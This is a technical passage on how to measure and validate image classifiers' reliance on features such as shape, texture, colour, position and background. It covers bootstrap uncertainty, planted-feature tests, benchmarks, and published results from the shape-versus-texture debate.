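Some artefacts appear only when an edit changes the image. For example, pasting a truck back into its own outline hides seams that would be visible against a new background, so this control misses their effect. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, measures reliance on backgrounds with ImageNet-9, a test set that has a better control. It includes two sets of composite pictures made by pasting objects onto backgrounds from other photographs. The backgrounds come from photographs of the same class in the first set and of a random class in the second. Both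 sets contain cut edges, so the drop in accuracy from the first to the second mostly reflects the content of the background.

Masking needs a control too, because the masked areas can themselves mislead a network. In one example from Kang and colleagues, a ResNet-50 labelled a partly masked corgi a doormat, but vision transformers still classified it correctly when the researchers left the masked patches out of the input.

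### The sample is too small

With too few samples, the indices depend heavily on which settings the analyst happened to draw. The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty without any new runs of the network:

1. Take the $N$ rows of the sampling matrices, keeping the outputs that belong to one row together.
2. Draw $N$ rows at random, allowing repeats, and recompute every index.
3. Do this about 1,000 times.
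4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

To test whether colour matters more than position, the analyst can compute the difference between their indices in each resample. If the range of differences includes zero, the ranking remains uncertain. When the settings come from a Sobol sequence, the rows are not independent draws, so it is safer to repeat the analysis with several randomised versions of the sequence. If the analysis covers many photographs, the analyst should resample those as well.

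A share of variance cannot be negative, but its estimate can. Suppose that a feature has no effect at all. Changing it leaves the output the same, so Jansen's formula for the first-order index reduces, for large $N$, to the correlation between the outputs for matrices $A$ and $B$. These outputs are independent, so the estimate varies around 0 with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

and is negative about half the time. With 1,000 base samples, the standard error is about 0.03, so an index of −0.03 is ordinary noise around zero. An index of −0.2 would be more than six standard errors below zero, and probably comes from a programming mistake, such as comparing the wrong rows. With only 100 base samples, an index of −0.1 would be unremarkable. If an index keeps moving as the sample grows, the analyst needs more runs before reporting it.

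Another easy check is to include a dummy feature, a setting that the feature-to-image function ignores. Its total index from Jansen's formula should be exactly 0, because the two images in each pair are identical. If it isn't, something else is changing between the runs, such as the random seed of an image generator.

The bootstrap cannot show whether the network would behave the same way if it were trained again. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a text classifier whose attention weights, which many people read as a measure of importance, fell only on the words that determined the label. When they trained the same network ten more times, all the copies were over 97% accurate, but the share of attention on those words averaged 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7%. Claims about an architecture or a training method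 therefore need to be tested on several trained copies.

### The average hides opposite effects

Suppose an analyst applies the same hue shift to two photographs of trucks:

| Photograph | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck on a road | 1.2 | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| Truck in a field | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Suppose that changing the hue of a set of photographs changes a network's output by 0 on average, the same as for a network that ignores hue, but the mean absolute change is 0.3. Reporting both numbers, along with a histogram of the changes, shows that the network responds to hue. If the histogram has two peaks, the analyst can look for what separates the two groups of photographs, which may be the background. Accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. If an edit corrects 50 predictions and makes 50 correct ones wrong, accuracy stays the same, so it helps to count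 the predictions that switch.

Even when effects all have the same sign, their mean can describe most images poorly. Kang and colleagues scored each photograph by dividing the effect of the most influential patch outside an object's bounding box by the effect of the most influential patch inside it. A score above 1 means that the most influential patch was outside the box. For photographs that at least one of their networks misclassified, one network's scores had a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 1.64. Scores below 0 should be rare, so a spread this wide implies that most photographs scored below the mean and a few scored far above it.

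### A feature is missing from the list

An analysis can only attribute effects to features on its list. If an unlisted feature stays fixed while the analyst edits images, the results omit its influence. If the unlisted feature changes along with a listed one, the analysis attributes the effects of both to the listed feature.

Comparing how much the network's output varies in the analysis with how much it varies across real images can reveal missing features. If a logit has a variance of 10 across real photographs of trucks, but only 2 when the analyst varies colour, position and lighting over their natural ranges, those features account for roughly a fifth of the real variation. The rest may come from legitimate features, such as the truck's shape, or from spurious ones. If the output varies more across the edited images than across real ones, the ranges may be too wide, or the network may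 be reacting to editing artefacts.

The comparison does not identify the missing feature. To find candidates, the analyst can measure the listed features in real photographs, predict the logit from those measurements, and check what the photographs with the largest prediction errors have in common.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched for unlisted features in all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They split each class's logit into components that vary strongly among the class's training images. For ten components per class, a person looked at the images with the highest values and at a synthetic image showing what the component responds to. For example, the second component for "hummingbird" represented bird feeders, which appear in 15% of that class's training images. The search took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. They found 322 spurious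 features in 230 classes.

### A correct index is mistaken for a fault

A large sensitivity index shows that a feature affects the output, but the network may be right to use that feature. If lamp colour accounts for 90% of the variance in a traffic light classifier's output, the classifier is probably working as intended. It would be faulty if changing the lamp from red to green had no effect. Before calling the network's reliance on a feature an error, the analyst should therefore check whether changing that feature changes the correct label.

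Reliance on a spurious feature may do little harm. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that people also use context to become more confident in a decision. They call a spurious feature harmful if it can make a network predict a class by itself. To test this, they found real photographs that contain the feature but not the object. Four networks labelled photographs of feeders without birds as "hummingbird" and photographs of graffiti without a train as "freight car". The photographs were unedited, so an editing artefact cannot explain the errors. Because the researchers selected the photographs, these examples show that the errors happen but not how often.

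The scores from the patch-removal test are also easy to misread. Among correctly classified photographs, "ping-pong ball" had one of the highest average scores, up to 4.83. Kang and colleagues explain that these balls are often too small for the network to detect reliably, so it infers the class from the surroundings. In one photograph of a rapeseed field, the bounding box covers only a few plants. The rest of the field therefore counts as surroundings, and a high score reflects how someone drew the box more than a fault in the network.

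### Planting a feature

None of these checks shows directly that an analysis is right, because we don't know which features an ordinary network truly relies on. Researchers can instead plant a feature in the training data, make sure that the network relies on it, and check whether the analysis recovers it.

The strictest version comes from Zhou and colleagues, who used photographs of similar bird species:

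1. Take 1,000 training photographs of each of two species.
2. Assign the labels at random, so that the birds carry no information about them.
3. Make the same kind of change to every photograph with a positive label, such as a hue shift in part of the image. Leave the others unchanged.
4. Train a network and test it on new photographs prepared in the same way.

A network that ignores the planted change should reach only 50% accuracy, so one that scores above 95% must rely on the change almost exclusively. The researchers trained 100 networks this way, using hue shifts, brightness changes, blur, noise or watermarks as the planted change, and 70 of them scored above 95%.

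Saliency maps for networks trained to rely on a planted change should have highlighted only the altered regions, but none of the five methods did so consistently. On average, the best method, SHAP, placed 69% of its attribution in these regions, which covered 40% of the image. Most of the maps also failed to track the networks' growing reliance on the planted change during training. The researchers recommend a "dry run" of any method on networks of this kind before using it on the network of interest. For instance, an analyst who plans to vary hue and species could first test the method on a network with a planted hue change, where hue should explain nearly all of the variance.

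The labels can also be only partly random. If each photograph keeps its original label with a probability of 80%, a network that looks only at the bird has an expected accuracy of at most 80%. An accuracy of 95% then proves that the network uses the planted change, though it may use the bird as well. This test is closer to real data, where a legitimate feature and a spurious one both help, but it is less certain how much importance the analysis should assign to each.

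### Planting does not guarantee reliance

A network may ignore a planted feature if the labels are not randomized. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier test in which dogs and birds always appeared on different backgrounds. A network trained on these pictures was highly accurate from either the animal or the background alone, so a map that highlighted the animal was not necessarily wrong. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) avoids part of this difficulty by comparing pairs of networks, one of which should rely on a feature more than the other.

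*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted background sounds in recordings and tested whether classifiers did worse without them. Four of the five sounds had an effect, including wind behind birdsong. Removing a ticking clock from recordings of dogs made no significant difference, so the paper used that pair as a negative control, a case where a detection method should find nothing.

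Researchers therefore need to confirm separately that the network relies on the planted feature, by adding or removing it and counting how many predictions switch, as Adebayo and colleagues did. Negative controls matter because saliency maps can raise false alarms. In the same study, even for networks that did not use the hospital tag, the maps scored above 0.4 for visual similarity to a map of the tag alone, on a scale where unrelated photographs score below 0.005. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may still be effective at detecting unknown spurious features.

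### Ready-made benchmarks

Two different datasets are called Biased-MNIST. In the one that *FLAC* (2023) describes, each digit has its own background colour in 99% to 99.9% of the images, depending on the version, and the other images have a random background colour. If a network is trained on this dataset, an analysis should find that the network relies strongly on background colour.

The other version, from *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (2021), links the digit to seven features: the digit's colour, size and position, the background's texture and colour, and the shape and colour of nearby letters. Each link holds in 70% of the images.

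The dataset is less suitable for testing whether an analysis can rank features, because all seven links are equally strong. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) offers Multi-Color MNIST, which has two background colours linked to the digit with different strengths. On this dataset, the bias-reduction method that had done best on the seven-feature dataset could discover only the stronger link.

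UrbanCars, a dataset Li and colleagues built from photographs, has two spurious features, the background and an object beside the car. The network has to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of city cars have a city background and 95% have a city object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars follow the same pattern with country backgrounds and objects. The background and object match the car type independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of the pictures, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The test pictures contain all combinations equally often.

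The benchmark measures how far accuracy falls when the background is unusual, when the object is unusual, and when both are. If the fall for both is larger than the sum of the separate falls, the features interact in their effect on accuracy. An analyst can compare this interaction with the one a Sobol analysis finds, though they may not match exactly because the Sobol analysis measures effects on the model's output rather than its accuracy.

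Li and colleagues also found a spurious feature that nobody had planted. Many ImageNet training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of the carton photographs in the validation set do. To measure the watermark's effect, they added a similar transparent watermark to every validation photograph and called the result ImageNet-W.

| Network | Accuracy without watermark | Accuracy with watermark | Change in accuracy on cartons |
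|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 49.4% | +40 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.9% | 67.2% | +34 points |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 76.5% | 72.1% | +12 points |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | 86.9% | 83.4% | +30 points |

Across all the networks they tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points, while accuracy on cartons rose by 26.7.

The rise in accuracy for cartons is better evidence of reliance on the mark than the overall fall, because a mark that merely covered the object would lower accuracy. The overall fall combines the effects of reliance and covering. For ResNet-50, the average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, while accuracy fell by 26.7, so much of the loss probably has another cause. A control mark of the same size and transparency, but without characters, would help to separate the two effects. The carton figures are also imprecise, because the validation set has only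 50 photographs per class and a rise of 12 points is a net gain of only six photographs.

### Recent tests of detection methods

Researchers found in 2025 and 2026 that planted features are easiest to detect when they are simple, common and confined to one place. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a method that traces an error to regions of the training images. To test it, the researchers added a small patch to a varying share of the dog pictures in a subset of CIFAR-10. As the share increased, networks more often mistook ships with the patch for dogs, and the method placed more of its attribution on the patch. This pattern is useful to check for in any dry run, because a working analysis should report more reliance on a feature when the network relies on it more.

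Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained networks on small datasets in which 98% of the images in each class followed a spurious rule. They used SpRAy, which groups similar saliency maps, to identify the images that broke the rule. It performed poorly with complex features and with such rare exceptions. With 1,000 validation images, each class would have only ten exceptions, so a single image would change the measured accuracy on those exceptions by 10 percentage points. An analyst who can edit the feature can avoid this problem by creating as many exceptions as necessary.

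The study by Kang and colleagues is much larger but does not use planted features. The researchers took 38,775 ImageNet photographs, removed each photograph's 196 patches one at a time, and recorded how far the network's confidence in the correct class fell. They tested three vision transformers with the same architecture. One was trained in the ordinary way with labels, and the other two were first trained without labels, one using DINO and the other MAE.

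Among photographs that all three networks classified correctly, the strongest patch outside the box was on average 0.64 times as strong as the strongest patch inside it for ordinary training, 0.35 times for DINO and 0.68 times for MAE. How a network is trained therefore seems to affect how much it uses the surroundings. The method also picked out watermarks in some photographs.

The results of Kang and colleagues only partly support their further conclusion that the networks rely more on surroundings in misclassified photographs. The ratio was higher for misclassified photographs overall, mainly because of those with small objects. When objects covered more than 80 patches, the ratio was lower for misclassified photographs in the network with ordinary training and the one with MAE. In these two networks, it was also lower for misclassified photographs when the researchers compared the average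 patches outside and inside the box instead of the strongest ones.

Removing one patch at a time also misses redundant evidence. If either of two patches is enough for the prediction, removing only one has no effect, so both appear unimportant. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate their scores against known spurious features. Networks trained on UrbanCars would be a natural first test, because the background and the added object are known.

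### What a report should state

A reader should be able to repeat the analysis and judge how far to trust it. For this, a report should state:

- the network, how many trained copies the analyst tested, and whether the output is a logit or a probability
- the features, with their ranges and distributions, and whether they varied independently
- how the analyst edited the images, with examples at both ends of each range
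- how much each edit changed the other features, and how the output responded to the same processing without a change of feature
- how many photographs the analysis used and how the analyst chose them
- the number of network runs and the sampling scheme, with an interval for every index and the error of any surrogate model
- the mean effect with its sign, the mean absolute effect, and the spread across photographs
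- how much the output varies across real images, compared with its variation in the analysis
- whether the same analysis recovered a planted feature, and whether it found nothing in a network that does not use that feature
- which features should affect the label, and how often changing the others altered a decision

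## What tests have found about shape, texture, colour and position

Researchers have measured the influence of shape, texture, colour and position in three ways. A preference test puts two features in conflict, such as a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, and records which one the prediction matches. A suppression test weakens one feature and measures the loss of accuracy. A variance analysis changes several features at once and divides the variation in the output among them.

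These measures can give different results for the same network. Suppose a network can recognise an elephant by either its skin or its outline, and relies on the skin when the two conflict. A preference test would show that the network favours texture, but removing the texture would not reduce its accuracy, because the outline is enough. Much of the dispute over texture comes from treating the two results as measurements of the same thing.

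### The cue-conflict experiment

Many researchers used to assume that convolutional networks recognise objects by combining edges into larger and larger shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, challenged this view with a preference test. They started from 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures in 16 categories, such as cat, bottle and truck. With style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, they made 1,280 images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. People and networks then assigned each image to one of the 16 categories. The score was

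$$\text{shape preference} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of answers that matched the shape and $n_t$ the number that matched the texture.

| | Shape preference |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The score leaves out answers that matched neither category. Geirhos and colleagues mention in a footnote that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

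They also showed that training can change the preference. When they trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which the textures of randomly chosen paintings replaced the original ones, its shape preference rose from 22% to 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after the usual training. Training on both versions and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs brought accuracy to 76.7%.

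### Removing a feature instead

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that a preference for texture does not show how much a network needs texture in ordinary photographs. A feature may win a conflict because it is more conspicuous. They also raise three objections to the experiment itself:

- The textures contained colour and pieces of outline as well, so an answer that matched the texture category may have followed one of those.
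- The texture filled the whole frame, including the background, while the shape occupied only part of it. Convolutional networks add up evidence over all positions, which favours the texture.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

The third objection affects only the people's score. Even if the icons inflated it, the networks' low scores would remain.

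Burgert and colleagues therefore measured how much accuracy fell when they suppressed each feature, using two edits per feature. To suppress shape, they cut the image into a grid and either shuffled the squares or rotated each one in place. To suppress texture, they used Gaussian blur or a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves strong edges. To suppress colour, they converted the image to grey or shuffled its colour channels.

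The shape and texture edits were checked on 800 ImageNet photographs. The texture score averages two measures of fine detail: the variation in brightness within small windows and the share of the image's energy at high spatial frequencies. The shape score averages two comparisons of edges before and after the edit. A score of 1 means no loss.

| Edit | Texture score | Shape score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled squares (6 by 6) | 1.00 | 0.18 |
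| Rotated squares (6 by 6) | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |

The bilateral filter removes only about half of the texture by this measure, while shuffling removes over 80% of the shape. Accuracy may therefore fall further after shuffling than after filtering partly because shuffling is the stronger edit. Shuffling also adds sharp seams, which can increase fine detail, but the texture scores of 1.00 cannot show an increase because Burgert and colleagues cap the score at 1.

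### The test with 16 categories

For the main test, Burgert and colleagues used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, mostly those that a ResNet50 had classified with the most confidence. Twenty people saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, either in its original form or with one feature suppressed, then chose a category from an alphabetical list of names or answered "not clear".

Shuffling a 3 by 3 grid represented the loss of global shape (the overall outline), and shuffling a 6 by 6 grid represented the loss of local shape (the contours of parts). The 6 by 6 shuffle also scrambles the overall outline, so its effect includes both losses. The table shows accuracy after each edit as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

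| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

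The two ResNet50 networks have the same architecture, so training alone raised the figure for local shape from 28% to 62%. EfficientNet kept only 24% despite modern training. CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images paired with text, matched people most closely.

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. However, the standard ResNet50 lost 20% of its accuracy when the filter removed about half of the texture, while people lost 2%. So the network relied on texture more than people did, as Geirhos and colleagues had argued, even though it lost more from shuffling.

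The scoring method exaggerates some of the losses. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer only if its probability exceeded 0.5, so an edit could turn a right answer into a wrong one by lowering the network's confidence. When they counted the most probable category instead, the figure for local shape rose from 28% to 36% for the standard ResNet50. For ConvNeXtV2 it rose from 65% to 75%, almost the same as for people.

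The seams between shuffled squares are another possible cause of the losses. To test this, Burgert and colleagues copied only the grid lines from a shuffled image onto the original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the networks kept the following shares of their accuracy:

| | Grid lines only | Shuffled squares |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard training | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 55% | 34% |
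| ConvNeXtV2 | 91% | 35% |

Shuffling always caused a larger loss than the grid lines alone, so seams cannot explain the whole effect. But for the modern ResNet50, the lines alone caused 45 of the 66 points of loss. Some of that may be a real effect of shape, because the lines interrupt the object's contours. Even so, the lines caused a loss of only 9 points for ConvNeXtV2, so differences between networks' "local shape" figures partly reflect how sensitive each network is to grid lines.

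Suppressing local shape reduced the network's performance more than suppressing texture did in 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network relied unusually little on local shape for classes such as zebra, corn, stone wall and spider's web, which all have distinctive patterns.

### Everyday, medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues repeated the suppression tests with ResNet50 networks for five everyday, five medical and five satellite datasets. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they subtracted the accuracy of guessing:

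$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

With five classes, for example, guessing gives 20%, so a fall from 60% to 40% counts as losing half of the accuracy.

On everyday photographs, suppressing shape reduced accuracy the most, while removing texture or colour reduced it only a little. The medical networks depended more on colour, especially for images of tissue, blood and skin. Chest X-rays were an exception because they have no colour to remove. The satellite networks depended strongly on texture and also lost accuracy without colour. Satellite image classes such as fields and residential areas have characteristic patterns but no fixed outline.

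Training accounts for part of these differences. The everyday networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, while the others started from scratch. When satellite networks also started from ImageNet weights, they lost up to 20% less from suppressing texture or colour, but the general pattern stayed the same.

An earlier suppression test, in *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2021), varied the task while keeping one class the same. Networks were trained to tell pigs either from cats, dogs and lions or from hippopotamuses, walruses and sea lions. Smoothing the texture of the pigs hurt performance more in the second task, where only the pigs had hair. The size of the difference is uncertain because each task had only 50 validation images, but the result makes sense, since a texture that all the classes share does little to distinguish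 them. The same architecture can therefore rely on texture much more in one application than in another.

### Interactions between shape and texture

Suppressing one feature at a time can miss interactions, like any one-at-a-time analysis. Take two imaginary networks with these accuracies:

| | Shape and texture | Shape only | Texture only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
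| Both features are necessary | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Removing either feature alone doesn't lower the first network's accuracy, so both features look irrelevant. Removing either one lowers the second network's accuracy by 80 points, so the separate losses add up to 160 points, although its accuracy with both features is only 90. The interaction between the features is the accuracy with both, minus the two accuracies with only one, plus the accuracy with neither. It is −80 points for the first network and +80 for the second.

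Burgert and colleagues suppressed features in pairs on the everyday datasets. The networks kept the most accuracy when only shape remained, less with only texture, and almost none with only colour. This supports the researchers' ranking, but they did not calculate the interactions between features, which could be large, as they were in the weld study.

### Replies from 2026

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also criticise the 2018 images in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. When they asked people to name the texture in these images, agreement was 0.29, compared with 0.73 for the shape, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With all 1,000 ImageNet labels available, convolutional networks named the shape correctly in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The published preferences therefore depend heavily on restricting the answers to 16 categories.

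A further problem is that shape preference is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Training can therefore raise shape preference just by making a network worse at recognising textures. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues stored the weights of ResNets with fewer bits, shape preference on the 2018 images rose while accuracy fell.

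Kim and colleagues' own test uses 6,000 images that show either a shape or a texture in nearly pure form, from classes that people recognise mainly by that feature. For each image, the network ranks all the labels and scores 1 divided by the rank of the correct label. Its average score is its sensitivity to that feature, and the texture preference compares its sensitivities to texture and shape. By this measure, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the 2018 images. This fits the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues, but the value also depends on how recognisable Kim and colleagues made each set of images, because shapes that were harder to recognise would have raised the texture preference.

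Separate sensitivities to shape and texture are more informative than their ratio. Among 32 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both. Kim and colleagues also found a shape preference in all six of the large OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models they tested. On the 2018 images, only one of the three OpenCLIP models had a statistically significant shape preference.

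Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) reply directly to Burgert and colleagues in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. Like Burgert and colleagues, they measured loss of accuracy, but they argue that shuffling and filtering may destroy different amounts of useful information. The shape score can't show whether they do, because moving a picture sideways by five pixels lowers the score sharply even though the object remains just as recognisable.

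To put the edits on a common scale, Jiang and colleagues described each image by its patterns at several scales and positions. They then found the combinations of these measurements that best separated the 16 categories in unedited images. If $J$ is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, the damage from an edit is

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{edited}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

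For example, a fall in $J$ from 4 to 1 gives an SDI of 0.75. Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to suppress texture and grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly, to suppress shape. They applied each at many strengths. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from grid distortion. The researchers conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

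Jiang and colleagues also changed the edits, which may explain more of the reversal than the common scale does. In a pilot test with one strength of each edit and no matching, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. ResNet50 kept 64% of its accuracy after blur and 72% after distortion. In the earlier test, the standard ResNet50 kept 80% after the bilateral filter and 28% after the finer shuffle. Gaussian blur also weakens edges more than the bilateral filter does, so some of the accuracy lost to blur may be due to lost shape information.

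Jiang and colleagues fitted the scale to the same 800 images on which they measured the damage, using up to 512 components. With so many components, accidental details can help separate the categories, so SDI may partly measure the loss of those details.

How much an edit lowers people's accuracy is another rough measure of its strength. In the 16-category test, people kept 98% of their accuracy after the bilateral filter and 76% after the finer shuffle, so the shuffle removed more useful information. Dividing the standard ResNet50's figures by people's gives 81% for texture and 36% for local shape, so by this measure the network still lost more from shuffling.

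Whether shape or texture appears to matter more thus depends on the edits, so an analyst should report a loss of accuracy "from Gaussian blur" or "from shuffling" instead of a general reliance on texture or shape. The advantage of some newer networks varies less with the edit. In the pilot test, vision transformers kept an average of 84% of their accuracy after either blur or distortion, while convolutional networks kept 68% after blur and 72% after distortion.

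### Colour

In *Color-Dependent Prediction Stability of Popular CNN Image Classification Architectures*, Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues measured how much accuracy older networks lose when the hue of ImageNet photographs changes. They rotated the hue in steps of 10 degrees and averaged the relative loss over all the shifts.

| Network | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 41.5% |
| VGG16 | 22.9% |
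| ResNet18 | 21.4% |
| DenseNet161 | 14.3% |
| ResNet50 | 11.3% |

Most of the loss in accuracy occurred within the first 30 degrees of hue rotation, and accuracy levelled off at around 80 degrees. Changes in saturation reduced accuracy by only 4.0% on average. Since rotating the hue can also change brightness, colour may not account for the whole loss.

Mertens and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to architecture, because networks with the same architecture reacted similarly after training on different large datasets. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested four architectures on six smaller datasets, using grey images and images with swapped colour channels, where red strawberries become blue. The architectures behaved similarly on each dataset, but the loss of accuracy differed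 a good deal between datasets. Grey images reduced accuracy much more for bird species than for breeds of pets.

Both studies compared several architectures and training datasets, and neither shows that only one of these factors matters. Mertens and colleagues also reported a result that weakens their own explanation. When they retrained three of the networks with random changes of hue, predictions became 12 to 19% more stable and accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed the same, so architecture alone does not determine how sensitive a network is to colour. Singh and colleagues likewise found that networks first trained on ImageNet depended less on colour.

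When Singh and colleagues made images grey, they removed the evidence from colour, so the fall in accuracy measures the effect of suppression. Giving an object the wrong colour, such as making a strawberry blue, also adds evidence for a wrong answer, so this edit partly tests preference. Consistent with this, accuracy was lower with wrong colours than with no colour.

The number and type of classes may explain why Burgert and colleagues' standard ResNet50 lost only 8% of its accuracy on grey photographs. It had to distinguish broad categories such as birds and boats, and colour matters less for that than for telling similar bird species apart.

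### Size, position and background

Photographers usually put their subject in the middle. In ImageNet, objects fill about half of the picture on average and rarely appear in the corners. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested the effect of changing an object's size and position. They cut out the rectangle containing each object, filled the hole with plausible background, and pasted the rectangle at one of three sizes in either the centre or the top right corner. They did this on the object's own background and on one from another photograph. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that scored 76.1% on the original photographs.

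| Object's share of the picture | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, other background | Corner, other background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| 14% | 56.5% | 52.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| 25% | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |

Because the design includes every combination, the Sobol formulas can also divide the variance in accuracy among the factors, assuming all twelve conditions are equally likely. The second ResNet-50 was trained with more extensive data augmentation (random changes to the training images).

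| Network | Size | Background | Position | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56% | 42% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50, more augmentation | 33% | 62% | 4% | 1% |
| ViT-Base | 45% | 53% | 0.3% | 2% |

Fatima and colleagues conclude that size has a far stronger effect than position, which is consistent with these shares. The shares depend on the ranges, however. An object that fills 6% of the picture is very small by ImageNet's standards, and shrinking it also removes detail, so the effect of size includes that of lower resolution. The interactions are small for average accuracy, but on a single photograph, size may still matter a great deal against one background and very little against another.

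Augmentation raised accuracy on the original photographs from 76.1% to 80.3%. But when objects were placed in the corner of a different background, it lowered accuracy at all three object sizes, from 46.6% to 36.4% for the largest. Higher accuracy on a standard test therefore did not mean less reliance on background or position.

The new background often contained evidence for another class, as a conflicting texture does. In one example, a ConvNeXt network recognised a goldfish that filled a quarter of the picture, but predicted "sea lion" when the fish was smaller. The fall in accuracy comes from both losing the helpful background and adding a misleading one.

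Adding noise to the background avoids most of this problem. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, with the exact outline of each object. They added random noise either to the object or to everything around it, at seven strengths, and measured the loss of accuracy. To compare networks that tolerate noise differently, they defined relative foreground sensitivity as

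$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

$a_{bg}$ is the accuracy with noise in the background, $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar a$ is their average. The denominator is the largest possible gap between the two accuracies at that average. With accuracies of 90% and 70%, the gap of 20 points is half of the possible 40, so RFS is 0.5. With 60% and 40%, the same gap gives 0.2. A negative value means that noise in the background reduced accuracy more than noise on the object.

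On average, the networks were more sensitive to the object than to the background, but the difference depended on training. ResNets had their lowest RFS after adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to mislead the network. This made them more robust to such changes but relatively more dependent on the background. Networks that learned without class labels, by comparing images or matching them with text, also had lower RFS. In transformers, RFS rose with the noise level, while in ResNets it stayed roughly constant, so ranking these networks requires testing at more than one noise level.

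Classification of ships and birds was often more sensitive to noise in the background than to noise on the object. A network may have learned to associate these classes with water or sky, but the noise test alone cannot show which part of the background matters.

### Variance inside three networks

Kharyuk and colleagues measured shares of variance for the activations of units inside a network as well as for its final scores. They tested AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 with two sets of edits. The first set consisted of erasing a rectangle, sharpening the image, shifting it with wrap-around, converting it to grey and blurring it. The second consisted of mirroring the image, rotating it, blurring an ellipse, and changing brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. They varied the edits within each set together.

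As a baseline, they also measured accuracy after each edit alone. The table converts their results to relative losses.

| Edit | AlexNet | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 40% | 25% | 21% |
| Grey | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Erased rectangle | 30% | 15% | 18% |
| Blur | 20% | 16% | 11% |
| Rotation | 13% | 12% | 10% |
| Shift | 11% | 5% | 5% |
| Mirroring | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The hue losses for AlexNet and ResNet18 are close to those that Mertens and colleagues found, which makes both sets of figures more credible. Shifting the image had a small effect, and Fatima and colleagues also found that position had a weak effect.

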